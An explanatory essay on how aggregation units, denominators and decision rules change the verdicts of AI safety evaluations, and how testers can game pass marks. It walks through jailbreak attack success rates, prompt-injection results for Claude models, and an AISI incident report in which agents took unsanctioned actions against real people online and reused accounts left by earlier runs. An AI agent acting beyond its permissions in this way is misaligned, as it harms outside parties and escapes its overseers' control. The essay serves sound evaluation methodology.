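# Choice of aggregation unit and threshold gaming in safety evaluation reporting

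## How a safety test becomes a pass or a fail

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something that its developer, a customer or a regulator doesn't want it to do, such as helping with a weapon or deleting files without permission. Testers give the system many requests or tasks, label the results as acceptable or not, and combine the labels into one figure, which they compare with a pass mark. How they combine the labels can determine whether the system passes, even when everyone agrees on the labels.

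In an invented example, testers write 20 harmful requests and give each one to a chatbot five times, in a new conversation each time. Nine of the 100 responses contain harmful help. Four of those came from one request, and the other five came from five different requests. To pass, the chatbot needs a failure rate below 10%. It passes if the rate is the share of responses that contain harmful help (9%), but fails if the rate is the share of requests that produced harmful help at least once (6 in 20, or 30%).

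### From response to verdict

Each of the twenty requests is a scenario, meaning one test item, such as a prompt, a task or a requested behaviour. An attempt is one run of the system on one scenario, and it yields one response. A chatbot's response is a piece of text, while the response of an agent, which acts through software tools over many steps, is the record of everything it did. Testers run a scenario several times because most language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.

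A judge then labels the response. The judge may be a person, a short program or another language model, and it can label responses wrongly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a paper on behavioural experiments with AI systems as participants, cites evidence that language-model judges have systematic biases, that an answer's position affects their scores, and that scores shift between versions of the judge. In the example, one more "failure" label would bring the count to 10 in 100, and the chatbot's failure rate would no longer be below 10%.

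Testers must next choose the denominator, the set of units they count, which includes deciding how to treat outputs that are empty, invalid or in dispute. Suppose twelve of the 100 responses came back blank after a server error. Testers who count them get a failure rate of 9%, while testers who drop them get 9 in 88, which is 10.2% and a fail. There is a reason for each choice, since a blank response harmed nobody but also doesn't show what the chatbot would have written. For refused answers, Vaccaro lists four treatments: exclude them, fill in an estimated value, try again, or make refusal its own category. Those options suit experiments in which a refusal is a missing answer, but in a test made of harmful requests a refusal is usually the result testers hope for, and excluding refusals would raise the failure rate a lot.

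Pooling turns the remaining labels into one number. It can happen within a scenario (five labels become "80% failed", or become "failed at least once") and then across scenarios. The thing that counts once in the final figure is the aggregation unit. It may be a response, a scenario, a category of related scenarios, or a whole run, which is one complete pass through the test. Write $x_{ij}=1$ if attempt $j$ on scenario $i$ fails and $x_{ij}=0$ if it does not, with $n$ scenarios and $k$ attempts on each. Three rates then come up again and again:

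- the response-level rate, failed responses divided by all responses: $\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\sum_j x_{ij}$
- the scenario-level rate, the failure rate within each scenario, averaged with equal weight per scenario: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j x_{ij}\big)$
- the any-of-k rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts fails: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j x_{ij}$

When every scenario has the same number of attempts, the response-level and scenario-level rates are equal (9% in the example, before anyone drops the blanks). They differ once some scenarios have more valid attempts than others. The any-of-k rate is never lower than the scenario-level rate and is usually higher.

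The last step is the decision rule, which compares the pooled figure with a threshold to give a pass or a fail. A result of exactly 10% fails if the rule is "below 10%" but passes if it is "no more than 10%". A stricter rule might require the upper confidence bound, the highest true rate that fits the observed count reasonably well, to be below 10%. For 9 failures in 100, that bound is about 16% by the standard methods, so the chatbot fails under this rule even though its observed rate is 9%.

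The unit that testers observe is always the response, because that is what the judge reads. The unit they analyse is whatever the decision rule counts, which may be larger. A line such as "we tested 100 responses" therefore leaves open whether the verdict rests on 100 units or on twenty. Attempts on the same scenario also tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering, so 100 responses to twenty requests carry less information than responses to 100 different requests would.

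### The estimand

The 30% and 9% figures in the example estimate different things, so it would be wrong to call the first honest and the second flattering. Statisticians call the real-world quantity that a reported figure should estimate the estimand, and there are two candidates for it here.

One question is how often a response fails. If $p_i$ is the chance that a single attempt on scenario $i$ fails, the estimand is the average of these chances, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$. This question is natural when each failure does separate damage, as when an agent deletes a customer's files, because twice as many failures then means about twice as much harm.

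The other question is what share of requests would produce a failure if a user kept trying. Here the estimand is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$, the average chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries. It suits harms where a single success is enough, such as instructions for making a poison, because four refusals don't prevent the harm if the fifth try succeeds. This estimand also depends on $k$, so it has no definite value until the testers specify how many times the user tries.

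A pass mark only makes sense for the estimand (the quantity being estimated) it was set for. If a company set a 10% limit for single responses, comparing the 30% with that limit mixes two different quantities. So does comparing a 9% response-level rate with a limit that a regulator wrote for determined attackers. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because the testers wrote only harmful requests. A 9% rate in the test does not imply a 9% rate in the chatbot's daily traffic.

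### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have argued for decades about this kind of dependence, with areas on a map in place of scenarios, and call it the modifiable areal unit problem. Gehlke and Biehl noticed parts of it in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979 (Wong, 2004, *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*). The units are "modifiable" because officials can redraw the borders of counties, census tracts and electoral districts, and each redrawing turns the same population into a different data set.

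Across Iowa's 99 counties, Openshaw and Taylor found a correlation of 0.3466 between the Republican share of the vote and the share of older residents (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). They then merged the counties at random into fewer, larger zones 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. The voters and their votes stayed the same, but the correlations varied around the county figure, and they varied more when there were fewer zones.

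A later reconstruction shows more clearly how far they can spread. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, generated artificial data on the map of Iowa's counties with the same starting correlation of 0.3466 and ran 1,000 random mergers. With 45 zones the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. With ten zones it ranged from −0.76 to 0.90, so an analyst could have "found" a strong relation in either direction. Reynolds chose to display this pair of variables in detail because its extremes were among the widest, so the figures show what is possible more than what is typical.

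Wong distinguishes the scale effect, which comes from merging or splitting areas, from the zoning effect, which comes from moving their borders while the number of areas stays roughly constant. Both occur in safety tests. Going from responses to scenarios to categories changes the scale, while redrawing the categories changes the zoning, which can matter just as much. Suppose the twenty requests fall into four categories of five, with 25 responses in each, and a rule forbids a failure rate above 20% in any category. If the request that failed four times shares a category with two of the requests that failed once, that category has 6 failures in 25, or 24%, and the chatbot fails. If those two requests are moved to other categories, with five requests still in each, the highest failure rate can drop to 4 in 25, or 16%.

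The analogy is imperfect because a safety test mostly reports an average, whereas Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, report, following earlier work in geography, that the most important effects appear in relations between variables and not in the average of a single variable. But averages can also move when the weights change. Wong gives the non-white share of the population of Washington, D.C. as 69% for the city as a whole, 72% as an average over its census tracts, and 56% as an average over its zip codes. An average over areas gives a zip code with few residents the same weight as one with many, just as a scenario-level rate gives a scenario with few attempts the same weight as one with many. The city-wide figure would meet a requirement of "more than 60%", but the zip-code average would not. The unit does not always matter, since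 the share of elderly residents stays between 11.5% and 13.1% whichever areas one uses.

Wong also points out that the effect of scale vanishes if all the small areas merged into a larger one have identical values. The equivalent for a safety test is a system that does the same thing on every attempt at a given scenario. With equal numbers of attempts, all three rates are then the same. Differences between them come from requests that fail only some of the time.

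Geographers and political scientists still disagree about what to do when results change with the choice of unit. Wong notes that some scholars deny this is a problem, because different scales reflect different processes and should give different results. Others accept that one data set can yield many results and want researchers to report the range. Lee and colleagues think the strongest response is to give a theoretical reason why only the chosen unit fits the process under study, and that reporting a range is second best. They reran a prominent analysis of the Brexit vote using larger statistical regions, which are common in other studies of the same question. In some models, the measure of import competition was no longer significantly associated with support for leaving the EU. They also doubt that repeating an analysis on a single alternative map should reassure anyone.

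The case for justifying the choice of unit looks stronger in safety testing than in geography, because testers can start from the harm they worry about and work out whether to count each response or each request once. Political scientists often have to use borders that somebody else drew for another purpose. Starting from the harm helps less with categories, since the line between "fraud" and "cybercrime", for example, may be as arbitrary as a county border.

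### Forking paths

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues described "researcher degrees of freedom", the flexible and often undisclosed choices about what data to collect, how to analyse them and what to report. According to Vaccaro's summary, these choices can inflate the rate of false findings without any intentional misconduct. In 2013, Gelman and Loken described a related problem as a "garden of forking paths". A researcher may run a single sensible analysis, rather than trying twenty and keeping the best, and still have a problem if different data would have led to a different sensible analysis.

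In the chatbot example, once the blank responses are excluded, the failure rate is 9 in 88 and the chatbot narrowly fails. An analyst notices that four of the nine failures come from one request, rereads it, and correctly judges the wording ambiguous. She removes that scenario with its five valid responses, and the rate falls to 5 in 83, or 6%, a comfortable pass. This single change is defensible, but she reread the request only because it had produced failures. If it had drawn five refusals, she would have had no reason to reread it, and the ambiguity would have stayed in the test unnoticed.

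Three pooled rates, two treatments of blanks, two of the ambiguous scenario and two decision rules already give 24 ways to get from one set of labels to a verdict. Vaccaro did a larger comparison of this kind for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question content, treatment of outliers and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Most of those choices change the experiment itself, and only a few concern the handling of finished data. The result therefore shows how much the measured effect can vary across all the choices together, but gives little indication of how much of that variation comes from pooling.

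Vaccaro argues that studies with human participants are naturally limited by the money and time each additional condition requires, while another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Re-pooling saved labels under another aggregation unit takes even less, because it needs no further calls to the model. Readers of the published result can't see the attempts that go unreported. Vaccaro's remedy is pre-registration, the deposit of a dated analysis plan before data collection begins.

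### Error, correction and gaming

A verdict that depends on the unit can come about in quite different ways, and they call for different judgements.

Testers can choose the wrong measure by mistake. Suppose a regulator ordered the chatbot test to learn whether a determined user could extract harmful help, and the testers planned from the outset to divide failed responses by all responses. Their 9% is the share of responses that failed, which doesn't establish whether a determined user could succeed. The measure would have been just as unsuitable if the result had been 2% or 40%, and nobody chose it to get a particular result.

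A correction can be justified even after the results are in. Say a bug sent one request to the chatbot fifty times and every other request five times, so that a single scenario dominates the response-level rate. Switching to the scenario-level rate fixes this, and the reason for switching holds whichever way the verdict moves. Lee and colleagues propose a standard for maps that is also useful here. Under it, an argument for the unit has to rest on the question under study and should persuade someone who has not seen the outcome.

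Threshold gaming means reaching a wanted verdict by choosing the unit, denominator, decision rule or pass mark based on the results. The term does not imply bad character, since an analyst who hopes for a pass can do this in good faith by rereading only the requests that failed.

Correction can be hard to tell from gaming in practice, because testers may find a sound reason for a change at a convenient moment. A change is a correction if the testers would have made it even if it had moved the result the other way. Leaving an unsuitable unit in place can also be gaming, if the testers discovered the problem after a pass and would have fixed it after a fail. Outsiders can almost never observe what the testers would have done, but they can sometimes find out when a change was made, whether the reason was written down before the results came in, and whether the testers applied the same repair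 to the scenarios that passed.

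## How the choice of unit changes the failure rate

### Ten tasks with ten attempts each

Suppose testers want to know whether an office agent deletes things without permission. They write ten scenarios, each an ordinary task, and run the agent ten times on each. The agent deletes something it should have kept in eight of the ten attempts at tidying a shared folder and in one of the ten attempts at archiving old backups. It never does this in the other eight scenarios. The folder and backup scenarios belong to a category of five about files, and the other five scenarios are about email. Everyone agrees on which of the 100 attempts failed, and the agent passes if its failure rate is below 10%.

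| What the testers count | Calculation | Failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses (response-level rate) | 9 of 100 | 9% | pass |
| Scenarios, by their average failure rate (scenario-level rate) | (80% + 10% + 8 × 0%) ÷ 10 | 9% | pass |
| Scenarios that fail in most attempts | 1 of 10 | 10% | fail |
| Scenarios that fail at least once (any-of-10 rate) | 2 of 10 | 20% | fail |
| Responses in the worst category | 9 of 50 | 18% | fail |
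| Runs with at least one failure | 8 or 9 of 10 | 80% or 90% | fail |

In the last row, a run is one attempt at each of the ten tasks. Eight of the ten runs include a failure on the folder task. The single backup failure is either in one of those eight or in one of the other two, so 80% or 90% of runs include a failure. This is far higher than 9%, and it is the relevant figure for a company whose agent does all ten tasks every night and whose manager wants to know how often something will be missing in the morning.

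The majority count fails by the narrowest possible margin, and it is a crude measure. The folder scenario would count as one failure whether the agent failed six times or ten, but would not count if it failed only five times. An agent that deleted files in four out of ten attempts at every task would have a response-level failure rate of 40% and a majority failure rate of zero.

As with the chatbot's categories, the failure rate for a category depends on how the testers group the tasks. If they had filed the backup task under email, the file category would have 8 failures in 40, or 20%, a higher rate than before despite one fewer failure. Averaging over categories of unequal size creates a further problem. If the folder and backup tasks formed one category and the other eight tasks formed another, the two failure rates would be 45% and 0%. Their average would be 22.5%, although the average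 over the ten scenarios would still be 9%.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

The response-level and scenario-level rates agree in the table only because every scenario had ten attempts. Suppose the testers run each of the eight clean scenarios another 20 times, and the agent again deletes nothing. The response-level rate falls to 9 in 260, or 3.5%, even though the agent is as likely to wreck a shared folder as before. The scenario-level rate stays at 9%.

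Repeating scenarios can also raise the response-level rate. If the testers instead run the folder task another 20 times and the agent keeps failing in 80% of attempts, the response-level rate rises to 25 in 120, or 21%, while the scenario-level rate again stays at 9%. Testers have ordinary reasons to do either, such as repeating the clean scenarios to look for rare failures or repeating the bad one to find out what is going wrong.

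Many tests also stop running a scenario after its first failure, which saves money. If the agent fails the folder task on its first attempt and the backup task on its sixth, the testers have 2 failures in 87 responses, a response-level rate of 2.3%. The scenario-level rate becomes 11.7%, because the folder task now has a failure rate of 1 in 1 and the backup task 1 in 6. The any-of-10 rate is still 20%. Stopping early doesn't affect the any-of-k rate, but testers who do it shouldn't report the other two rates.

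### From one attempt to many

If each attempt at a scenario fails with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ attempts go well is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The chance of at least one failure grows quickly with the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the chance of failure on each attempt is $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one failure is about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400, even though the system is no worse on any single attempt.

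The formula can't reliably convert one published rate into another, because the any-of-10 rate depends on how failures are spread across tasks. The office agent fails in 9% of responses, and putting $p = 9\%$ and $k = 10$ into the formula gives an any-of-10 rate of 61%. The actual rate is 20%, since eight of the nine failures fell on the same task and each failed task counts only once. With nine failures in 100 responses, the any-of-10 rate could be anything from 10% (all nine on one task) to 90% (one each on nine tasks).

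In mathematical terms, $1-(1-p)^k$ is a concave function of $p$, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens. For any such function, the average of the values is never more than the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The two sides are equal only if all scenarios are equally difficult (or if $k$ is 1). The right procedure is to apply the formula within each scenario and average afterwards. With failure chances of 80%, 10% and eight zeros this gives 16.5%. It isn't quite the observed 20%, because a task with a 10% failure chance fails at least once in only about two out of three sets of ten attempts, and in this test the backup task happened to do so.

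Even with the right procedure, ten attempts per scenario are a poor guide to what happens in ninety. If each of the eight clean scenarios had a 1% chance of failure per attempt, the agent would still get through all 80 attempts without a failure about 45% of the time, so the testers can't rule out that failure rate. The any-of-90 rate would then be about 68%, compared with 20% if the clean scenarios never fail.

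The formula is also accurate only if attempts are independent. A user who rewords a request after each refusal may be more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first, in which case the formula's result is too low.

### Attack success rates

Most of the published argument about units concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers report an "attack success rate" for them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that this rate is usually a share of goals, despite its name. A goal is one harmful request, and the attacker may have many attempts at it. Researchers can therefore raise the rate just by changing how many attempts count towards each goal.

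Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the pooling step is part of the estimand, the quantity that an attack success rate estimates. Defining the estimand requires specifying the population of requests, what counts as success, the attacker's resources, and how the labels on single attempts are combined into one label per request. Two rates that combine the labels differently estimate different quantities, and a larger sample doesn't change that. A comparison has what they call conceptual coherence if it would support the claim were both quantities known exactly. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, which no doctor would accept however many patients took part.

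A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an earlier one on the same model. The 89% was the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% came from a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

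Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to see how much of the difference came from counting. They used the same 100 harmful prompts and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 generation settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures (the settings with the most randomness). The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as randomness increased.

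The explanation is the same as for the office agent. With more randomness, the chance of success fell for many prompts but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. The average hardly changed, but the successes were spread over more prompts, which raises an any-of-k rate. An analyst who looked only at the any-of-49 figures would conclude that random settings make each response more dangerous, which was false for most settings.

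An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 prompts and reported an 88% success rate for its best method on the smaller Llama 2 model, with about 50 attempts per prompt. Its baseline without a jailbreak was 31%, from one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts without a jailbreak 50 times each at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of them. The two groups used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, and many of the prompts were not harmful to begin with (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). The figures are therefore weak evidence about how safe the model is. They are better evidence that a method given 50 attempts per prompt should be compared with a baseline given the same number.

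Comparing categories raises a similar problem. The people who write the prompts rarely calibrate difficulty across categories, so a model may fail more often on "hate" than on "adult content" only because the hate prompts were harder to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were a sample of what users actually send.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 requests. On one model, a method based on rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. But rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request, in five separate searches, while DeepInception generated one. The researchers then allowed each method at most five responses per request, which limited rewriting to a single search. Rewriting dropped to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%, so rewriting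 went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. They warn against attributing the whole swing to the number of attempts, since rewriting also lost four of its five starting points. They did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

In one experiment, researchers sent 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they sampled one response per request, none of the three automated judges counted any response as a success. When they sampled 100 responses per request, without changing the requests, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The 100% came from a program that only checks that refusal phrases are absent, and some of the responses it accepted were incoherent. One researcher's informal reading put the share at about 42%.

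Even at 50%, the model passes by one figure and fails by the other if the pass mark lies between them. Yet the zero and the 50% can both be correct for the same model. If all requests were equally difficult, an any-of-100 rate of 50% would mean each response had about a 0.7% chance of failing, and a single pass through 50 requests would then produce no failures about 70% of the time. The models in both papers are small and old by 2026 standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems, although the arithmetic still applies.

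### Current systems under two units

Developers of newer models have begun to publish both kinds of rate, mostly for prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table covers the model without additional safeguards. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column shows what the formula would give from the attempt rate alone.

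| Claude Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, with thinking | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 31% |
| Browser, without thinking | 10 | 4.30% | 15 of 129 (11.6%) | 36% |
| Coding, with thinking | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 67% |
| Coding, without thinking | 200 | 0.41% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56% |
| Computer use, with thinking | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 66% |
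| Computer use, without thinking | 200 | 0.39% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 54% |

If Anthropic set a 10% pass mark for these tests, which it does not, browser use without thinking would pass on the attempt rate but fail on the scenario rate. The formula overestimates the scenario rate in every case, most of all for computer use, where all the successful attacks (about 15 out of 2,800 attempts with thinking) occurred in a single scenario. Coding and computer use with thinking have nearly the same attempt rate, but attackers succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios and only one in 14 computer-use scenarios, a difference that can't be worked out from the attempt rates alone.

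The choice of unit can even change whether a safeguard appears to help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took the coding test, first alone and then with probes, an extra layer that checks incoming material for hidden instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a developer could truthfully report the result as either a slight improvement or a slight deterioration.

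In practice, the any-of-k rate grows quickly with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The first estimate is close, but the second is much too high because by then the scenarios that are easy to break have already failed and only the resistant ones are left. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th.

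Anthropic has since retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now reports results for up to 15 attempts on a newer benchmark, built with Gray Swan and others. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Anthropic compares the 2.0% with the 3.1% success rate of a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures use different units, but the mismatch doesn't favor Opus 5, because fewer attempts could only have lowered its rate. If Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts had been higher than Sol's after one, the comparison would not have shown which model was more resistant to attack.

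Some developers don't publish the results needed for such comparisons. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026, it found that only Anthropic's included results at several attempt counts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 had a single score for prompt injection, and Google had published no prompt-injection evaluation for its Gemini 3 models.

Evaluations of agents can also count either runs or actions, because one run can contain several bad acts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This means 8.2% of runs contained at least one such action. There were also 15.6 actions per 100 runs, but that figure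 isn't a failure rate because it can exceed 100.

The failure rate also changes when runs are grouped by model. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The five other models took none in 44 runs. Under a hypothetical limit of 10% of runs, the test as a whole would therefore pass, but Mythos 5 would fail.

AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not fully separate either, because an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. Even the run is therefore arguably too small a unit. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' protective filters, and it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so none of these percentages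 should be taken as a rate for ordinary use.

### Matching the unit to the harm

The response-level rate suits harm that adds up with each failure, but it applies to real use only if testers attempt each task about as often as customers request it. If tidying shared folders made up half of the office agent's daily work, the agent would fail in more than 40% of its tasks, not 9%.

Testers who don't know how often each task will come up are better off with the scenario-level rate, because extra attempts on a convenient or troublesome scenario don't change its weight. But a task that customers request once a year then counts as much as one they request every hour. If usage data arrive later, the testers can reweight the rates for individual scenarios.

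The any-of-k rate suits harm that needs only one success, such as a leaked password. Choosing $k$, the number of attempts, is difficult because a system with any weakness will look bad if $k$ is large enough. Anthropic describes its 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. If a service suspends accounts after five blocked requests, $k = 5$ is easier to justify than $k = 200$, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

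The any-of-k rate is also very sensitive to wrong labels. If the single failure on the backup task were a judge's mistake, the office agent's any-of-10 rate would fall from 20% to 10%, while its response-level rate would fall only from 9% to 8%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks would report successful attacks on about 39.5% of requests to a system that never failed, if each request had 50 attempts and the judge's mistakes were independent. Anyone who sets a pass mark for an any-of-k rate should therefore check the judge's accuracy on whole sets of attempts as well as on single responses.

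A limit for each category makes sense where good behaviour in one area can't compensate for bad behaviour in another. The office agent's perfect record with email doesn't help a customer who bought it to manage files. The majority count has a narrower use, which is to list the tasks a developer should repair first. I can't find a good argument for using it as a pass mark on its own.

 

Whole runs are the natural unit for long agent tasks because several bad acts may follow from one decision, and counting each act would exaggerate how often the agent goes wrong. But when runs are counted, one with a single minor lapse weighs as much as one with a sustained attack on an outside project, so the count also needs some measure of severity.

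Testers can compute most of these rates from the same saved labels, so publishing two or three of them takes almost no extra work. Nguyen and colleagues go further and suggest plotting the share of requests with a success against the number of attempts, $k$. This curve is more informative than any single point on it, but someone still has to choose one value of $k$ to set a pass mark.

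## How the choice of unit changes the statistical verdict

The office agent's average failure rate is 9% whether testers count responses or scenarios, so a pass mark based only on the average gives the same verdict either way. The unit matters when the decision rule accounts for uncertainty, because ten scenarios are much weaker evidence than 100 unrelated responses.

Suppose the agent passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 15%. A valid method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. Testers usually calculate the bound by adding a multiple of the standard error to the average. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if they repeated the test.

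If they treat the 100 responses as independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09\times 0.91/100}$, or 2.9 percentage points, and the agent passes:

$$9\% + 1.645\times 2.86\% = 13.7\%.$$

They can instead treat the ten scenario rates (80%, 10% and eight zeros) as the data. These have a standard deviation of 25.1 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 8.0 points. The multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.833, the t value for ten observations, because ten values give only a rough idea of the spread. The average is still 9%, but the agent now fails:

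$$9\% + 1.833\times 7.95\% = 23.6\%.$$

The 23.6% upper bound is rough, because the method works best when the data are not too lopsided, and here eight of the ten values are zero. The same method gives a lower bound of −5.6%, which is impossible for a failure rate. The upper bound can also be too low. If one in ten tasks of this kind were as bad as the folder task, testers who wrote ten tasks would miss all the bad ones 35% of the time. With only the other nine tasks, the office agent's upper bound would have been 3.2%. The scenario-level calculation is good enough to show that ten tasks don't support a pass, but it isn't accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

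### Clustering and effective sample size

The two standard errors differ because attempts at the same task are clustered. Survey statisticians measure how much information clustering costs with the design effect, which Kish proposed in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). It is the actual variance of an average (the square of its standard error) divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. With $m$ attempts at every scenario, it is approximately

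$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between scenarios. If $\rho=0$, attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and the design effect is 1. If $\rho=1$, every attempt at a scenario gives the same result, and ten attempts are worth one.

For the office agent the design effect is $(7.95/2.86)^2$, or about 7.7, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.75. Dividing 100 by 7.7 gives the effective sample size: the 100 responses carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. (Estimating $\rho$ directly from the variation within and between tasks gives 0.69 and an effective sample of 14.)

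Ten tasks with a $\rho$ of 0.75 would never be worth more than about 13.4 independent responses, however many times the testers ran them. But the upper bound that assumes independence would keep falling with each repetition. If the failure rate stayed at 9%, that bound would be 10.5% after 1,000 responses and below 10% after about 2,200. Testers who used it could get the agent under almost any limit above 9% by repeating the same ten tasks.

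The effect of clustering varies widely between data sets. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was only 0.258, but it reduced the effective sample size to 407. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect of clustering in data from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

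Repeated judging has the same problem as repeated attempts, because a judge that misreads a response once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

Testers who count harmful scenarios can still get the wrong interval if they divide by a count of something else, such as responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts. Four in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. A reader who divided four by 1,640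 would get an interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.62%. If a rule required the upper end to be below 1%, this mistake would change the model's result from fail to pass.

### Error bars for language models

Clustered standard errors came to AI evaluation from the social sciences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to use them for language models, at a time when most developers published benchmark scores with no error bars at all. With $N$ responses and an overall rate $\bar x$, the formula can be written as

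$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j (x_{ij}-\bar x)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring the total, so eight failures on one task increase the result more than eight failures spread across eight tasks. For the office agent this gives 7.5 points, slightly less than the 8.0 above because the formula does not correct for the small number of clusters, but the agent fails with either figure.

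Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller's DROP clusters were different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) attributes the threefold gap to repeated sampling of the same question. The size of the gap for repeated attempts depends on the test.

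For repeated attempts, Miller recommends averaging the results for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages, as in the 8.0-point calculation. The variance of the overall average then has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\Big).$$

Extra scenarios ($n$) shrink both parts, but extra attempts ($k$) shrink only the second, the randomness of the system's behaviour within a scenario. If the testers had run their 100 attempts on 100 different office tasks with the same mix of difficulty, the standard error would have been about 3 points instead of 8.

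Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested what happens with few values. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With small clustered data sets, both ordinary and clustered intervals fell short of 95%. The only method that came close to 95% at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

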